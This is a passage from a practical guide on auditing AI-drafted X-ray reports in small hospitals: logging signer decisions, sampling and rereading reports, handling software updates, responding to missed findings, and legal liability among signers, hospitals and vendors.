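| Image opened | 14:12 |
| Earlier images | None |
| First impression | L effusion, ?shadow R apex |
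| AI tool and version | Name, 3.2 |
| Important changes and reasons | R changed to L (side marker); shadow added; "unchanged" deleted (no earlier image) |
| Urgent message | Dr Mensah, 14:20 |
| Signer and time signed | A. Owusu, 14:26 |

The signer fills in the first four columns before looking at the draft. A clerk can enter the examination number in advance and write the software version at the top of each page, so the signer only has to note a change of version. If the hospital prints its reports, the signer can correct the printed draft in ink, initial the important changes and file the draft behind the final copy.

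In a bound book with numbered pages, nobody can change an old entry without leaving a trace, but a spreadsheet is easier to search. A hospital that prefers a spreadsheet should give each signer a separate login, turn on the change history, and save a read-only copy at the end of each day.

Filling in the entries for a normal X-ray takes perhaps 20 seconds, since most are a time, a dash or a single word. That would use up most of the half-minute that a draft saves on each report, and it adds 20 minutes a day at 60 examinations. A hospital that cannot spare the time should at least keep the original draft, the first impression, the reasons for important changes, and the signer's name and time.

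## Auditing signed and unsigned reports

A signature identifies the account that released a report, but it doesn't show that anyone looked at the image. Two American fraud cases illustrate this. People wrote the drafts in both, but the signers had the same job as someone who signs AI drafts.

In 2011 a jury convicted an Atlanta radiologist who sold remote reporting to hospitals that typically had no full-time radiologist. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Atlanta Radiologist Guilty of Fraudulently Passing Off Diagnoses Prepared by Non-Physician Employees* (2011), he signed over 70,000 reports in eight months but opened images fewer than 5,900 times. Assistants who were not doctors read most of the images. Employees signed dozens of reports with his password while he was on a plane. When investigators demanded the access logs, he told staff to destroy them and invent new ones.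 The U.S. Department of Justice (2011) reported that he received four and a half years in prison. A hospital that buys remote reporting should ask for a copy of the access log every month, before anyone has a reason to change it.

Timing how long radiologists take to sign reports helps only if someone acts on the results. The Radiology Group, another remote reporting company, agreed in 2024 to pay $3.1 million to settle a civil case. It admitted that one of its radiologists had repeatedly approved drafts from contractors in India without reviewing the relevant images, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney Announces $3.1 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Radiology Company*. The department's *Complaint-in-Intervention of the United States* alleges that the company had been timing its radiologists since 2017, and that it found this radiologist's times "notably short",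 asked for more realistic ones, and kept using him. It also alleges that he approved one abdominal CT report in under 16 seconds.

### Five measures of checking

A hospital that keeps a record of each report can measure how well clinicians check AI drafts by tracking the discrepancy rate in a random sample, the override rate, the share of drafts signed unchanged, and the time from opening to signing. It can also use test cases with known errors.

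For the discrepancy rate, an expert rereads a random sample of images and compares the result with the signed reports. Suppose three signers each receive 1,000 drafts:

| | Signer A | Signer B | Signer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Wrong drafts corrected | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Correct drafts made wrong | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong signed reports | 20 (2%) | 20 (2%) | 30 (3%) |
| Overrides | 30 (3%) | 0 | 40 (4%) |

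Signers A and B have the same discrepancy rate, but B made no corrections and had better software. To tell them apart, the hospital has to compare the expert's reading with both the original drafts and the signed reports.

The figure of 50 wrong drafts is invented, but it isn't extreme. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists found at least one omission in 12.7% of AI drafts and 8.0% of radiologists' own reports, though many of the omissions may have been trivial. Some discrepancies are differences of opinion, because experts also disagree with each other. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a study in which reviewers accepted 70.5% of AI chest X-ray reports and only 73.3% of radiologists' reports.

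Signer C has the highest override rate and also signs the most errors. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI result and the final decision, then counting changes from correct to incorrect and from incorrect to correct. Override rates also depend on temperament. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists using the same system accepted 68%, 66% and 41% of its suggestions.

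The share of drafts signed unchanged is easy to misread. *KnowBench* (2026), a paper about software that drafts clinical notes, reports that clinicians signed 97.99% of the drafted content without changing its substance, and treats this as effort saved. That figure could mean that the software was excellent or that clinicians had stopped reading the drafts.

Signing times reveal only the worst cases. Sixteen seconds is too short to read an abdominal CT, but a clinician who took four minutes could have been reading carefully or talking on the phone. A hospital should compare signing times only within one type of examination.

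Test cases are the most direct way to measure how well signers check drafts. The hospital takes old images with a settled diagnosis, writes drafts with known errors, such as the wrong side or a missing nodule, and mixes them into the signer's queue. If errors are too common, signers become suspicious and look harder than usual. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, far more than a signer should meet in routine work. One planted error per 50 drafts is more realistic, but a signer who reads 1,000 drafts will then meet only 20. Someone who catches 12 of those 20 could have a true catch rate from 36% to 81%. A test this small can identify a signer who catches almost nothing but can't rank two competent ones.

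Signers should know that the hospital runs such tests, but not when it runs them. The test patients need invented names, and the system must block release of their reports. Otherwise, a ward may start looking for a nonexistent patient with a collapsed lung.

### Scoring the discrepancies

A misplaced comma and a missed cancer should not count equally. The best-known scale is RADPEER, which the American College of Radiology's *RADPEER Instructions and FAQ* sets out as follows:

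| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The reviewer agrees with the report |
| 2 | An understandable miss |
| 3 | A finding that readers should get right most of the time |
| a or b, added to 2 or 3 | Unlikely (a) or likely (b) to matter clinically |

Under this scale, a signer who failed to correct a report that put the woman's fluid on the wrong side would probably score 3b. Missing the faint shadow behind her collarbone might score 2b. A local committee or medical director reviews every score of 2b, 3a or 3b before the group submits it.

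In the American programme, a radiologist reading a new image scores the report on the patient's previous one. This takes little time, but it leaves out patients who never return, and the reviewer may already know how the disease developed. The college has set no benchmarks. It advises a radiologist who works alone to arrange reviews by a holiday replacement or a nearby academic department.

The scores are also unreliable. In a study described by the journalist Evan Godt, agreement between raters using an earlier version of the scale was 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers concluded that it had "little worth" for comparing doctors or facilities. A small hospital can still use the categories to decide which cases to discuss, but it should have a second expert read anything serious and ignore small differences between signers. Scores from different studies may not be comparable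 either. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, the published version of the Chinese drafting trial, reports RADPEER agreement scores of 4.30 and 4.14, which are too high for a scale that ends at 3.

Audits also depend on reviewers completing the reviews they are assigned. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* reports that radiologists in a Canadian pilot did not complete 24% of the 2,241 reviews assigned to them, and that one radiologist completed only 26% of theirs. If reviewers skip the difficult cases, the audit will underestimate the error rate.

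Many American departments now prefer peer learning, in which colleagues discuss cases without grading each other. Most of the 547 radiologists who answered a survey worked this way, according to Health Imaging's *Most radiologists have moved toward peer learning, but many want more standardization*. The American College of Radiology announced a replacement for its own programme in 2026, called RADPEER QI, which combines grading with peer learning (American College of Radiology, *RADPEER*). Peer learning suits a hospital with two doctors, who have good reason to grade each other leniently, but the hospital still needs an outside expert to measure its error rate.

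### Audits in India, Russia and Vietnam

*Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* (Vijayakumar, Rama Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) audited 1,250 on-call CT scans at a hospital in Pondicherry, India. Trainees wrote provisional reports without AI, and consultants issued final ones within 24 hours. The two differed in 14% of cases, and in 6% the difference could have changed the diagnosis or treatment. Ten patients had delayed treatment, but the researchers recorded no adverse outcomes. First-year trainees had discrepancies in 18% of cases and third-years in about 7%. However, the yearly figures add up to 152 discrepancies, not the 175 in the main result.

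The true error rate was probably higher. The consultants were finalising the trainees' reports, so any mistake they let through counted as agreement. An audit of AI drafts would have the same flaw if it assumed the signed report was correct.

Other audits give similar figures. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* found discrepancies in 14.5% of 993 urgent CT and MRI examinations, and 5.6% would have altered treatment. In Moscow, reviewers for *Telemedicine-based system for quality management and peer review in radiology* (Morozov, Guseva and colleagues, 2018) remotely reread 23,199 CT and MRI examinations and found clinically significant discrepancies in 6%. If a hospital's audit finds no discrepancies in its CT reports, the hospital should check the audit for flaws before concluding that the clinicians who signed the reports made no errors.

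Software can have a low disagreement rate with radiologists on a condition even if it misses every case they report. In *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction*, Sanchez, Alford and colleagues (2023) compared the output of DrAid, a chest X-ray program, with the final reports on 9,775 patients at Nam Dinh Hospital in Vietnam. The program and the reports disagreed 6.5% of the time, averaged across findings. They disagreed about pneumonia in only 0.1% of patients, but the radiologists had reported pneumonia in only 0.1%, and the software had identified none of those cases. They disagreed 26.6% of the time on whether an X-ray was free of findings. One radiologist had labelled more than 99% of the X-rays, so the figures largely reflect one person's habits.

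### How many reports to reread

Signer A's reports were wrong 2% of the time, so a random sample of 100 has about a 13% chance of containing no errors (0.98^100 ≈ 0.13). If the expert spots only 80% of the errors, the chance of finding none rises to 20%. A hospital needs to sample about 150 reports for a 95% chance of including at least one error. If it finds two errors in 100 reports, the true rate could still be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%.

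A hospital that sends out results the AI has called normal, without a clinician's signature, needs to know how many are wrong. Suppose an expert rereads 300 of them, chosen at random, and finds no missed abnormality. If the true miss rate were 1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so the hospital can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. When a sample contains no misses, dividing three by the sample size gives this approximate upper limit, a shortcut called the rule of three.

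Checking 300 samples at five a day takes 60 days. A hospital that releases 50 normal results a day will have sent out 3,000 by then, and up to 30 could be wrong. One miss among the 300 raises the upper limit on the miss rate to about 1.6%, and the hospital would need about 475 samples in total, with no second miss, to bring it back below 1%.

The miss rate among normal results can be low because few patients are ill, so a low rate does not show that the software finds nearly all disease.

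Estimating miss rates for rare findings takes far larger samples. *Frequency of Missed Findings on Chest Radiographs (CXRs)* covered 2,407 patients at eight American and Indian sites, but had fewer than 11 missed cases of some findings, including collapsed lungs and rib fractures. A small hospital can't estimate its miss rate for collapsed lungs by sampling, so it should investigate every missed case it hears about.

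### A plan for a hospital with 60 X-rays a day

If a hospital has no radiologist and a medical officer signs its AI-drafted X-ray reports, a radiologist at a teaching hospital or a remote service can reread the X-rays for the audit. The radiologist should see the image and the request, but not the draft or the signed report, and write their own findings. Someone other than the signer should then compare those findings with the draft and the signed report. If a remote company signs some of the reports, a different company should reread those X-rays.

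*An Evaluation of the Quality of Plain Radiograph Interpretations by Radiology Trainees* used a schedule that a small hospital could copy. On two Mondays a month, the researchers selected 25 reports, and two consultants reread the images without seeing the reports and settled their differences by discussion. At 200 rupees each, the lowest Indian price for a remote reading, 25 rereadings by one radiologist would cost 5,000 rupees. If the hospital releases normal reports unsigned, it also needs the five daily samples reread, at 1,000 rupees a day.

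A clerk can draw the sample with a spreadsheet's random-number function after the signer has finished. Every examination since the last draw, including those from nights and weekends, should have the same chance of being selected. The trainee study excluded X-rays without a report and images that staff could not retrieve. A hospital should include both and count them as failures.

The hospital should review a second set of reports, chosen because they were signed very quickly, involved a disputed override or drew a complaint from the ward. Radiology Business' *Why radiologists should think twice about RADPEER and consider nonrandom peer review* summarises the argument that targeted review finds many more errors to learn from. The hospital must exclude the deliberately chosen reports from its error rate because they would inflate it.

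Software can help select reports for audit. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, a program compared its own findings with 25,104 existing reports and flagged 5,289 disagreements. A radiologist dismissed most of them at a glance and found 47 clinically relevant misses in under five hours. That count is a minimum, because the comparison could not detect anything that both the program and the original reader missed. For the same reason, a hospital should audit with a different program from the one its signers already see. Software that checks only the text of a report is a weaker substitute. One such program, *RadCoT*, missed about a quarter of complex interpretive errors, and its developers expect more false alarms where errors are rare.

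Checking reports against results from the patient's later care is cheaper than having an expert reread the images, and sometimes better. In its 2026 guidance, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, Britain's Royal College of Radiologists names pathology results or the patient's final outcome as the ideal standard, with a radiologist's report or follow-up imaging as alternatives.

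| Follow-up | Errors it can expose | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Sputum tests | Tuberculosis after a low score or a "normal" report | Few patients with low scores get a test |
| Return within 30 days with the same complaint | Missed fracture, pneumonia or fluid | Some patients go elsewhere or die at home; others have a new illness |
| Later CT scan, operation or chest drain | Wrong side, missed mass, false alarm | Covers mainly the sickest patients |

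A clerk can check the month's "normal" reports against the tuberculosis register in an hour or two. Patients may not come back even if their reports were wrong, so each month the hospital could telephone 20 who have not returned.

### Updates, new machines and different patients

An audit describes the software, equipment and patients of the period it covered. The college's guidance gives two examples of how quickly a software update can change results. At one breast-screening site, a routine upgrade to the mammography machine's software tripled the share of women whom the AI flagged for recall, to nearly 50%, until staff set a new threshold. After an update to a program that measures lung nodules, the old and new versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases. Their size measurements differed enough to alter follow-up in about 20% of patients.

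The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that members complain of updates that vendors do not announce or explain. A hospital should require advance notice of updates in the contract and have someone check the version number every week. It should also keep about 100 old images with known findings and run them through each new version before signers see its results. Old images cannot test a new X-ray machine, so an expert should read the first 50 or so images from that machine. After a new version or a new machine, the count towards 300 clean samples starts again.

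Changes in patient mix are harder to spot. If a tuberculosis clinic opens next door, more X-rays will be abnormal, and more of the software's "normal" results will be wrong even though the software hasn't changed. The simplest warning sign is a change in the share of X-rays the software flags. A hospital that takes 300 X-rays a week and usually sees 30% flagged should expect between about 66 and 114 flags in almost every week, and a count outside that range needs an explanation.

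To detect slower changes, *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tested CUSUM, which keeps a running total of small departures from the usual level and needs no expert readings. The system also flagged unusual images, most of which had real quality problems such as bad positioning. After a sudden change, it may therefore be worth talking to the radiographer before complaining to the vendor.

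The college's guidance does not cover tools based on large language models, so a hospital that uses AI drafts has to add its own checks of the text. The guidance also assumes staff that few small hospitals have. Even well-equipped departments are often at an early stage of monitoring AI. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* reports that ten of the people interviewed were not yet monitoring their AI, mostly because they had not put it into routine use.

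### When to retrain, change the threshold or suspend

The college tells departments to set their own limits. In its example, disagreement between the AI and the readers about collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% over two audits, which leads to a review of the affected cases and closer monitoring. Chance could easily produce that rise if each audit covered 100 examinations, but probably not if each covered 300.

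A small hospital might start with these rules and adjust them after six months:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Serious errors cluster in one signer's reports | Check that person's workload, retrain them, and have someone else read a share of their images meanwhile |
| A signer misses more than half of 20 planted errors | Retrain, then repeat the test with new cases |
| Several signers start making the same error | Check for a new software version or machine |
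| False alarms use up the sputum tests or CT referrals | Test a higher threshold on stored images |
| Tuberculosis turns up repeatedly below the threshold | Test a lower threshold on stored images |
| The version changes without notice | Hide the results until the 100 stored images pass |
| An unsigned "normal" hides an emergency | Stop unsigned release the same day |

A single missed case is a poor reason to lower a threshold, because doing so also produces more false alarms. The hospital should first count how many extra patients the lower threshold would flag and check that it can test them.

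Suspending the software can harm patients too. A medical officer who has relied on it for a year may miss more without it, and the queue will no longer be sorted by urgency. The hospital should therefore switch off only the function that failed. If an emergency was missed because a report was released unsigned, the software can still sort the queue while a clinician reads every image. If the software's drafts repeatedly mention earlier X-rays that don't exist, signers can write their own text and still use the software's marks on the image.

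After a suspension, someone has to review the unsigned reports already released. If the software changed 12 days ago and the hospital has released 50 unsigned normal reports a day since then, someone must read 600 images, starting with those of patients still on the ward. The person named to stop unsigned release should also be able to suspend any other part of the tool without waiting for the vendor's agreement.

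### Sharing results between hospitals

The Royal College of Radiologists wants Britain to build one national digital system for monitoring medical AI. Clinicians would flag errors, and the system would quickly alert other departments. Each new tool now needs its own monitoring arrangements, which adds to the work of busy departments. A national system would also ease the worry that vendors are "marking their own homework". The college admits that building it will take time. In the United States, the American College of Radiology already has a registry, Assess-AI, that helps practices monitor their tools.

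Pooling is even more useful for small hospitals. If ten hospitals each reread the images from five unsigned normal reports a day, they would have 3,000 samples after 60 days. If they found no misses, they could estimate that the overall miss rate was below about 0.1%. One hospital would need 600 days to collect as many samples. The hospitals would have to use the same software version and report each site's results separately, because the combined rate can hide a problem at one site, such as a faulty X-ray machine.

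A health ministry could start with a shared spreadsheet that lists the program, version, X-ray machine, error and date, with no patient names. A hospital that finds a fault could then warn the others before they sign the next day's reports.

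## Deciding who answers when a signed report is wrong

Suppose a radiologist rereading a hospital's audit sample finds a small nodule in the right lung of the man with the three-week cough. His X-ray was signed off as normal, and he went home eight weeks ago with antibiotics. The hospital doesn't yet know whether the software, the signer or the workload caused the miss, but it should act before it finds out, because a small nodule may still be curable.

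### What to do first

| When | Action | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | Trace the patient and book the next test | Treating doctor |
| Same day | Add a signed correction and ring everyone who received the original report | Signer, or another doctor if the signer is away |
| Same day | Save the image, AI output, draft, final report and access log | Records clerk |
| At the first visit | Explain the mistake to the patient | A senior doctor |
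| Within a week | Inform the vendor and the medical device regulator | A named manager |
| Within two weeks | Reread similar X-rays from the same signer and software version | An outside reader |

A message that only asks the man to return is easy to ignore if he has to pay for the bus. The caller should tell him that his X-ray needs another look, offer a date for the CT scan and, if possible, pay his fare. If his number no longer works, a community health worker can visit him, as they would when tracing a tuberculosis contact.

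The correction goes below the original report and never replaces it. It can be short: "Correction, 9 July. Small nodule in right lung, not described on 14 May. CT advised. Dr Mensah informed by telephone, 11:40."

The senior doctor should apologise to the patient and explain what the first report missed, what that could mean and what happens next. It is unwise to blame the software or a colleague before anyone has investigated. Under English law, an apology is not in itself an admission of negligence, but not every country has such a rule. The signer should therefore call their insurer the same day, without postponing the conversation with the patient.

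A cloud vendor may delete its logs after a few months or replace the software version, so the hospital should ask it in writing to keep both. Nobody involved in the error should have sole charge of the saved copy, because they may try to get rid of evidence, as the Atlanta radiologist did when he told his staff to destroy the access logs.

The vendor needs the software version, the threshold, the X-ray machine and a description of the miss, but not the patient's name. Regulators that take reports about medical devices include Anvisa in Brazil, SAHPRA in South Africa and the Pharmacy and Poisons Board in Kenya, and India has a national reporting programme. Ten hospitals reporting the same miss would be good evidence that the software is faulty, though one missed nodule does not prove it.

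### One missed tumour, four versions

Suppose the audit never selected this X-ray, and two years later the man has advanced lung cancer. Surgery two years earlier would probably have saved him. A medical officer employed by a public hospital was responsible for his report. The likely legal positions depend on what happened on the day of the X-ray.

| What happened | Signer | Hospital | Vendor | State |
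|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and signer both missed the nodule | Has a defence if a careful doctor could have missed it | Pays if the signer was negligent | Hard to sue over one miss | Pays if it runs the hospital |
| Software flagged it, signer dismissed it | Weak without a recorded reason | Pays if the signer was negligent | Safest | Pays if it runs the hospital |
| Software missed it, signer never looked | Faces discipline and probably a claim | Also at fault if the workload left no time to look | Will argue that a clinician had to check | Pays if it runs the hospital, and may have to explain the staffing |
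| Nobody signed | None, but the patient may sue the treating doctor | Answers directly for releasing the result | Exposed if it sold the tool for unsigned use | Exposed if a ministry chose the tool or ran the programme |

If the software and the signer both missed the nodule, the main question is how visible it was. The hospital can test this fairly by mixing the X-ray with 30 others and asking several doctors of the signer's grade to read them all, without telling them why. If most of them also miss the nodule, the signer has a good defence. The vendor also has a good defence, because a program with an advertised sensitivity of 95% can be expected to miss one abnormality in 20. To show that the program is defective, the patient would need evidence that it consistently misses more than advertised, such as a true sensitivity of 70%.

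A good signer has to dismiss most of the marks the software makes. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 X-rays show a tumour, and the software has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. It will flag 9 patients with tumours and 99 without, and a district hospital cannot send all 108 for a CT scan. If the signer dismisses a mark that turns out to be a tumour, that will look damning to a court that does not see the 99 correct dismissals. The hospital should be ready to produce these figures, together with the reason the signer wrote down at the time.

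A signer who never opened the image has behaved worst, and there will probably be proof of this in the access log. *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence*, an article on cancer care that discusses Romanian law, gives a similar example of malpractice, in which a doctor relies entirely on an AI recommendation and does not check the diagnosis. A claim for compensation could still fail if most careful doctors would have missed the nodule, because the failure to look would then not have caused the harm.

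Legal writers disagree about who is liable when nobody signed the report. The same article concludes that a hospital which lets AI decide without a doctor can be directly liable. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* places liability on the developer when a clinic uses an autonomous tool correctly. The two positions are compatible if using a tool correctly means using it for the purpose the vendor sold it for. A hospital has a much better case against the vendor if it followed the instructions of a product certified for unsigned release than if it created the risk itself by using a queue-sorting program to send out normal reports.

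The treating doctor could still be held responsible in that version. If the man was losing weight and coughing blood, a careful doctor would have investigated further whatever the software reported. A disclaimer like the one on the AIIMS report in Delhi would strengthen the case against a doctor who relied on the result alone.

### What mock jurors decided

Most malpractice cases settle in private or take years to reach a verdict. Researchers at Brown University and their colleagues have therefore tested invented cases on members of the American public. In 2025 they gave participants a case in which a radiologist missed an abnormality on a CT scan, which was a brain bleed for 652 people and lung cancer for 682. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five conditions, which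 varied in whether the radiologist had used AI, what the AI had found and whether participants learned its error rate.

| Brain bleed case | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants knew how often its all-clears are wrong | About one-third |
| AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

The radiologist's defence was clearly weaker when AI had flagged the bleed that the radiologist missed. It made little difference when AI had missed the bleed too. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that the gap between 50% and 56.3% of jurors siding with the patient could easily be due to chance. In the cancer case, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that 78.7% sided with the patient when AI had flagged the tumour. Jurors were more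 lenient in this case too when they were told how often the software's flags are false, which gives hospitals a good reason to measure their software's false alarms before anyone sues.

In 2026 the researchers tested whether the radiologist's way of working matters. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a study in which 282 people read about the brain bleed case, where AI had correctly flagged the scan. In one version the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag, and in the other the radiologist read it first without AI and then again with the flag. The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions, but 74.7% of participants sided with the patient after the single read, compared with 52.9% after the double read. With about 140 people in each group, the true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage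 points.

Some coverage adds that the double read brought the figure down to roughly the 56.3% seen without AI. The 56.3% matches the no-AI group in the 2025 study. The 2026 study had no such group, so the comparison is between separate samples and is only suggestive.

The reason for the effect is also unclear. Carey, in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, suggests that jurors punished doctors who seemed to rubber-stamp the AI, but the radiologist in the single-read version overruled it. Jurors may have thought that two reads show more care than one. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a double read helps when the AI also misses the abnormality.

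The participants also knew that the radiologist had read the scan twice, but someone signing a real report would need a locked record of their first impression to prove it.

### What this means outside the United States

The percentages do not predict results in India, Brazil or Kenya. India and Kenya do not use juries in civil cases, and Brazil uses them only for intentional crimes against life. A judge or a consumer commission would decide the man's claim, usually with expert evidence and written reasons. The American participants read a short description online and decided alone whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. They heard no expert witnesses and did not have to consider whether treatment was available.

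The radiologist in the case was also a specialist at a hospital that could treat a stroke within hours. People might be more lenient with a medical officer who has 60 X-rays to sign, or they might judge the officer more harshly for attempting the work at all.

In the experiments, the tumour seemed easier to find once people knew that a machine had found it. Judges could react the same way. A defence lawyer in Nairobi can reasonably prepare for that reaction but cannot quantify it.

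Fear of such judgements may change care before any court decides a case. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warned that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that this leads to anxiety and extra tests for patients (Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*). In a low-resource hospital, an unnecessary CT scan may also take a slot that another patient needs.

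### A death in Alabama

Courts have decided very few cases about medical software. Bettelheim reported in November 2026 that few precedents existed for how AI might change malpractice liability in radiology, and the Royal College of Radiologists made a similar point about British case law in January. The closest decided case concerned a heart-screening program in the United States and did not involve AI that reads images.

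Josh Sampson, aged 29, went to a family medicine clinic in Alabama in 2015 because his father had died of an inherited heart condition. Staff measured his heart with ultrasound and sent the measurements to HeartWise, a company in Texas. The company's software compared the measurements with fixed rules and reported the ultrasound result as normal, according to FindLaw's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*. A company representative testified that "no independent medical doctor reviews and evaluates this data" before the report goes back. A doctor at the clinic reviewed the report, and a nurse practitioner went through it with Sampson. He died 17 days later from an inherited disease of the heart muscle.

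A patient's widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. HeartWise argued that only the clinic and the doctors owed her husband a duty of care, because its program was for screening, not diagnosis. But the company had promised in its brochure to save patients months of searching for the right diagnosis.

The trial court dismissed all the claims. In 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court upheld part of that decision, reversed part and sent the case back. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). Only the negligence claim against the clinic and the doctors, who had never asked the court to dismiss it, seems to have survived.

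The appeal shows how a human reviewer can protect a vendor. The company kept its defence because doctors were formally the intermediaries between the software and the patient, even though the software's result reached the patient almost unchanged. A medical officer who signs AI drafts is in the same position. However, the appeal concerned one state's law, so it is weak evidence for what a court in India or Ghana would do.

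### The hospital as employer

Under a rule called vicarious liability, an employer usually has to pay for harm its staff cause through negligence at work. The patient does not have to prove that the hospital itself did anything wrong. English courts have applied the rule to hospital doctors since the 1950s. In Savita Garg v National Heart Institute (2004), the Supreme Court of India held that a hospital can be responsible for visiting doctors as well as permanent staff.

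Some writers would extend the rule to AI, treating the software as a subordinate whose supervisor is responsible for its mistakes. The rule fits software awkwardly, because a court normally asks whether the subordinate was careless, and software cannot be careless. It is simpler to ask whether people chose, tested and supervised the software properly.

The hospital's own negligence is separate from the signer's. A hospital could be at fault for using a tuberculosis program to rule out cancer, ignoring an audit, or giving one doctor 90 minutes for 60 reports. If a court finds the hospital at fault, it can divide the blame between the hospital and the signer.

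Remote reporting makes the employer harder to identify. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* notes that a hospital may not be liable for an independent on-call doctor, unless the patient had no way of knowing the doctor was independent. A patient who doesn't know which party is liable can sue all of them. In a lawsuit in the US state of Georgia, a patient who blames a misread CT scan for delayed stroke care named a hospital and two remote reading companies (Stempniak, in *Patient sues teleradiology firm, claiming CT misread delayed critical stroke care*). A hospital's contract with a remote reading company should therefore require the company to carry insurance that is valid where the patient lives.

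### Suing the vendor

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. In many countries the patient doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the harm. Both are difficult to prove with AI. Software that works as designed can still produce a wrong result, and Aldhafeeri points out that opaque software makes it hard to establish what caused an error. The vendor may also refuse to disclose how the software works because it is a trade secret.

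A new European directive will make claims against software manufacturers easier by treating software as a product and letting courts presume a defect in some cases where the technology makes proof excessively difficult. It applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. It will not directly help a patient in Kenya, even if the hospital uses the same program. India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019 allows claims against manufacturers for defects and inadequate warnings, but its definition of a product is suited to physical goods, so it is uncertain whether the act covers software.

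A hospital that adjusts the software may take on part of the vendor's liability. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* explains that a facility that customises an algorithm may be responsible if the altered version causes harm. Changing a threshold after an audit is often right, but the hospital should get the vendor's written agreement that the new setting is within the permitted range.

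### Disclaimers and indemnity clauses

Vendors commonly write that their software's output is for information only and that a clinician must confirm it. This disclaimer is fair if it describes how the product works, but less fair if the vendor also advertises the software as a replacement for a radiologist the hospital doesn't have. A hospital should keep the brochure, sales emails and demonstration slides, since they may be the best evidence of what the vendor promised.

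The patient never signed the licence, so its terms do not normally bind them. But the Alabama case suggests that a licence can help a vendor persuade a court that it owed the patient no duty. *Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology* finds little precedent for holding language model providers liable, partly because many models include a disclaimer or advice to consult a professional.

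An indemnity clause decides whether the hospital or the vendor pays. Some clauses make the customer cover the vendor's losses, and proposals from the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organisation in the United States, target such clauses (Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). A cap on the vendor's liability can matter just as much. If the cap is one year's fees of 200,000 rupees and a court awards the patient 2 million, the hospital must pay the other 1.8 million even if the software alone caused the error.

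Small hospitals have little bargaining power, but they can negotiate as a group or ask the ministry to negotiate for them. The most useful terms would make the vendor pay for defects and unannounced updates and require it to carry insurance. They would also allow the hospital to sue in its own country, because a promise to pay is worth little if the hospital has to enforce it abroad.

### How patients seek redress

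The man with lung cancer may never learn that his first X-ray showed the nodule. He has at most a slip of paper that says "normal", and his new doctors may not have the old image. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a presentation on an American insurer's website, notes that few negligent injuries lead to claims even in the United States. Where lawyers are expensive and hospitals keep poor records, most injured patients probably receive no compensation.

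| Route | What the patient may get | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer commission, India | Compensation | Does not cover hospitals that treat everyone free |
| Civil court | Compensation | Lawyers, expert witnesses and years of delay |
| Claim against the state | Compensation from public funds | Short time limits in some countries; slow payment |
| Professional council | A finding against the doctor | Usually no money |
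| Complaint to the hospital | An explanation, free treatment or a settlement | Depends on the hospital's goodwill |

India's consumer commissions are cheaper than civil courts and charge no fee for small cases. They have heard medical claims since the Supreme Court's decision in Indian Medical Association v V.P. Shantha (1995). That decision left out hospitals that treat everyone for free, so many of the poorest patients can't bring claims to the commissions. These patients can go to a civil court or occasionally win compensation from the state, as the man with head injuries did in West Bengal.

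Brazil's constitution makes the state responsible for harm that its agents cause, although in medical cases courts usually ask whether the care was faulty. Public defenders can represent patients who cannot afford a lawyer. In private care, the consumer code holds clinics to a stricter standard than individual doctors, who are liable only if the patient proves they were at fault.

In Kenya, a patient can complain to the medical council or sue the hospital's owner. A negligence claim against a public body there must usually begin within 12 months, and in India a consumer complaint must normally begin within two years. Courts can extend both periods, but a patient whose tumour takes two years to become apparent is at a disadvantage from the start.

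For most patients, the hospital's response matters more than liability law. A hospital that tells the man about the mistake, gives him a copy of both reports and pays for his CT scan has done more for him than most legal systems would. This may invite a few claims, as some managers will fear, but a hospital that hides an error is relying on patients' ignorance and loses the chance to treat them early.

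### Who should pay

Clinicians who sign reports, hospitals and vendors all have reasons to want someone else to pay when a report is wrong. In November 2026 the AMA called for laws to shield doctors from liability when they use AI as intended and it injures a patient. It also wants vendors to carry insurance, and hospitals and others that require a particular tool to be responsible for the errors it causes. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the tools, while the device makers' association opposes monitoring duties that ignore a product's risk.

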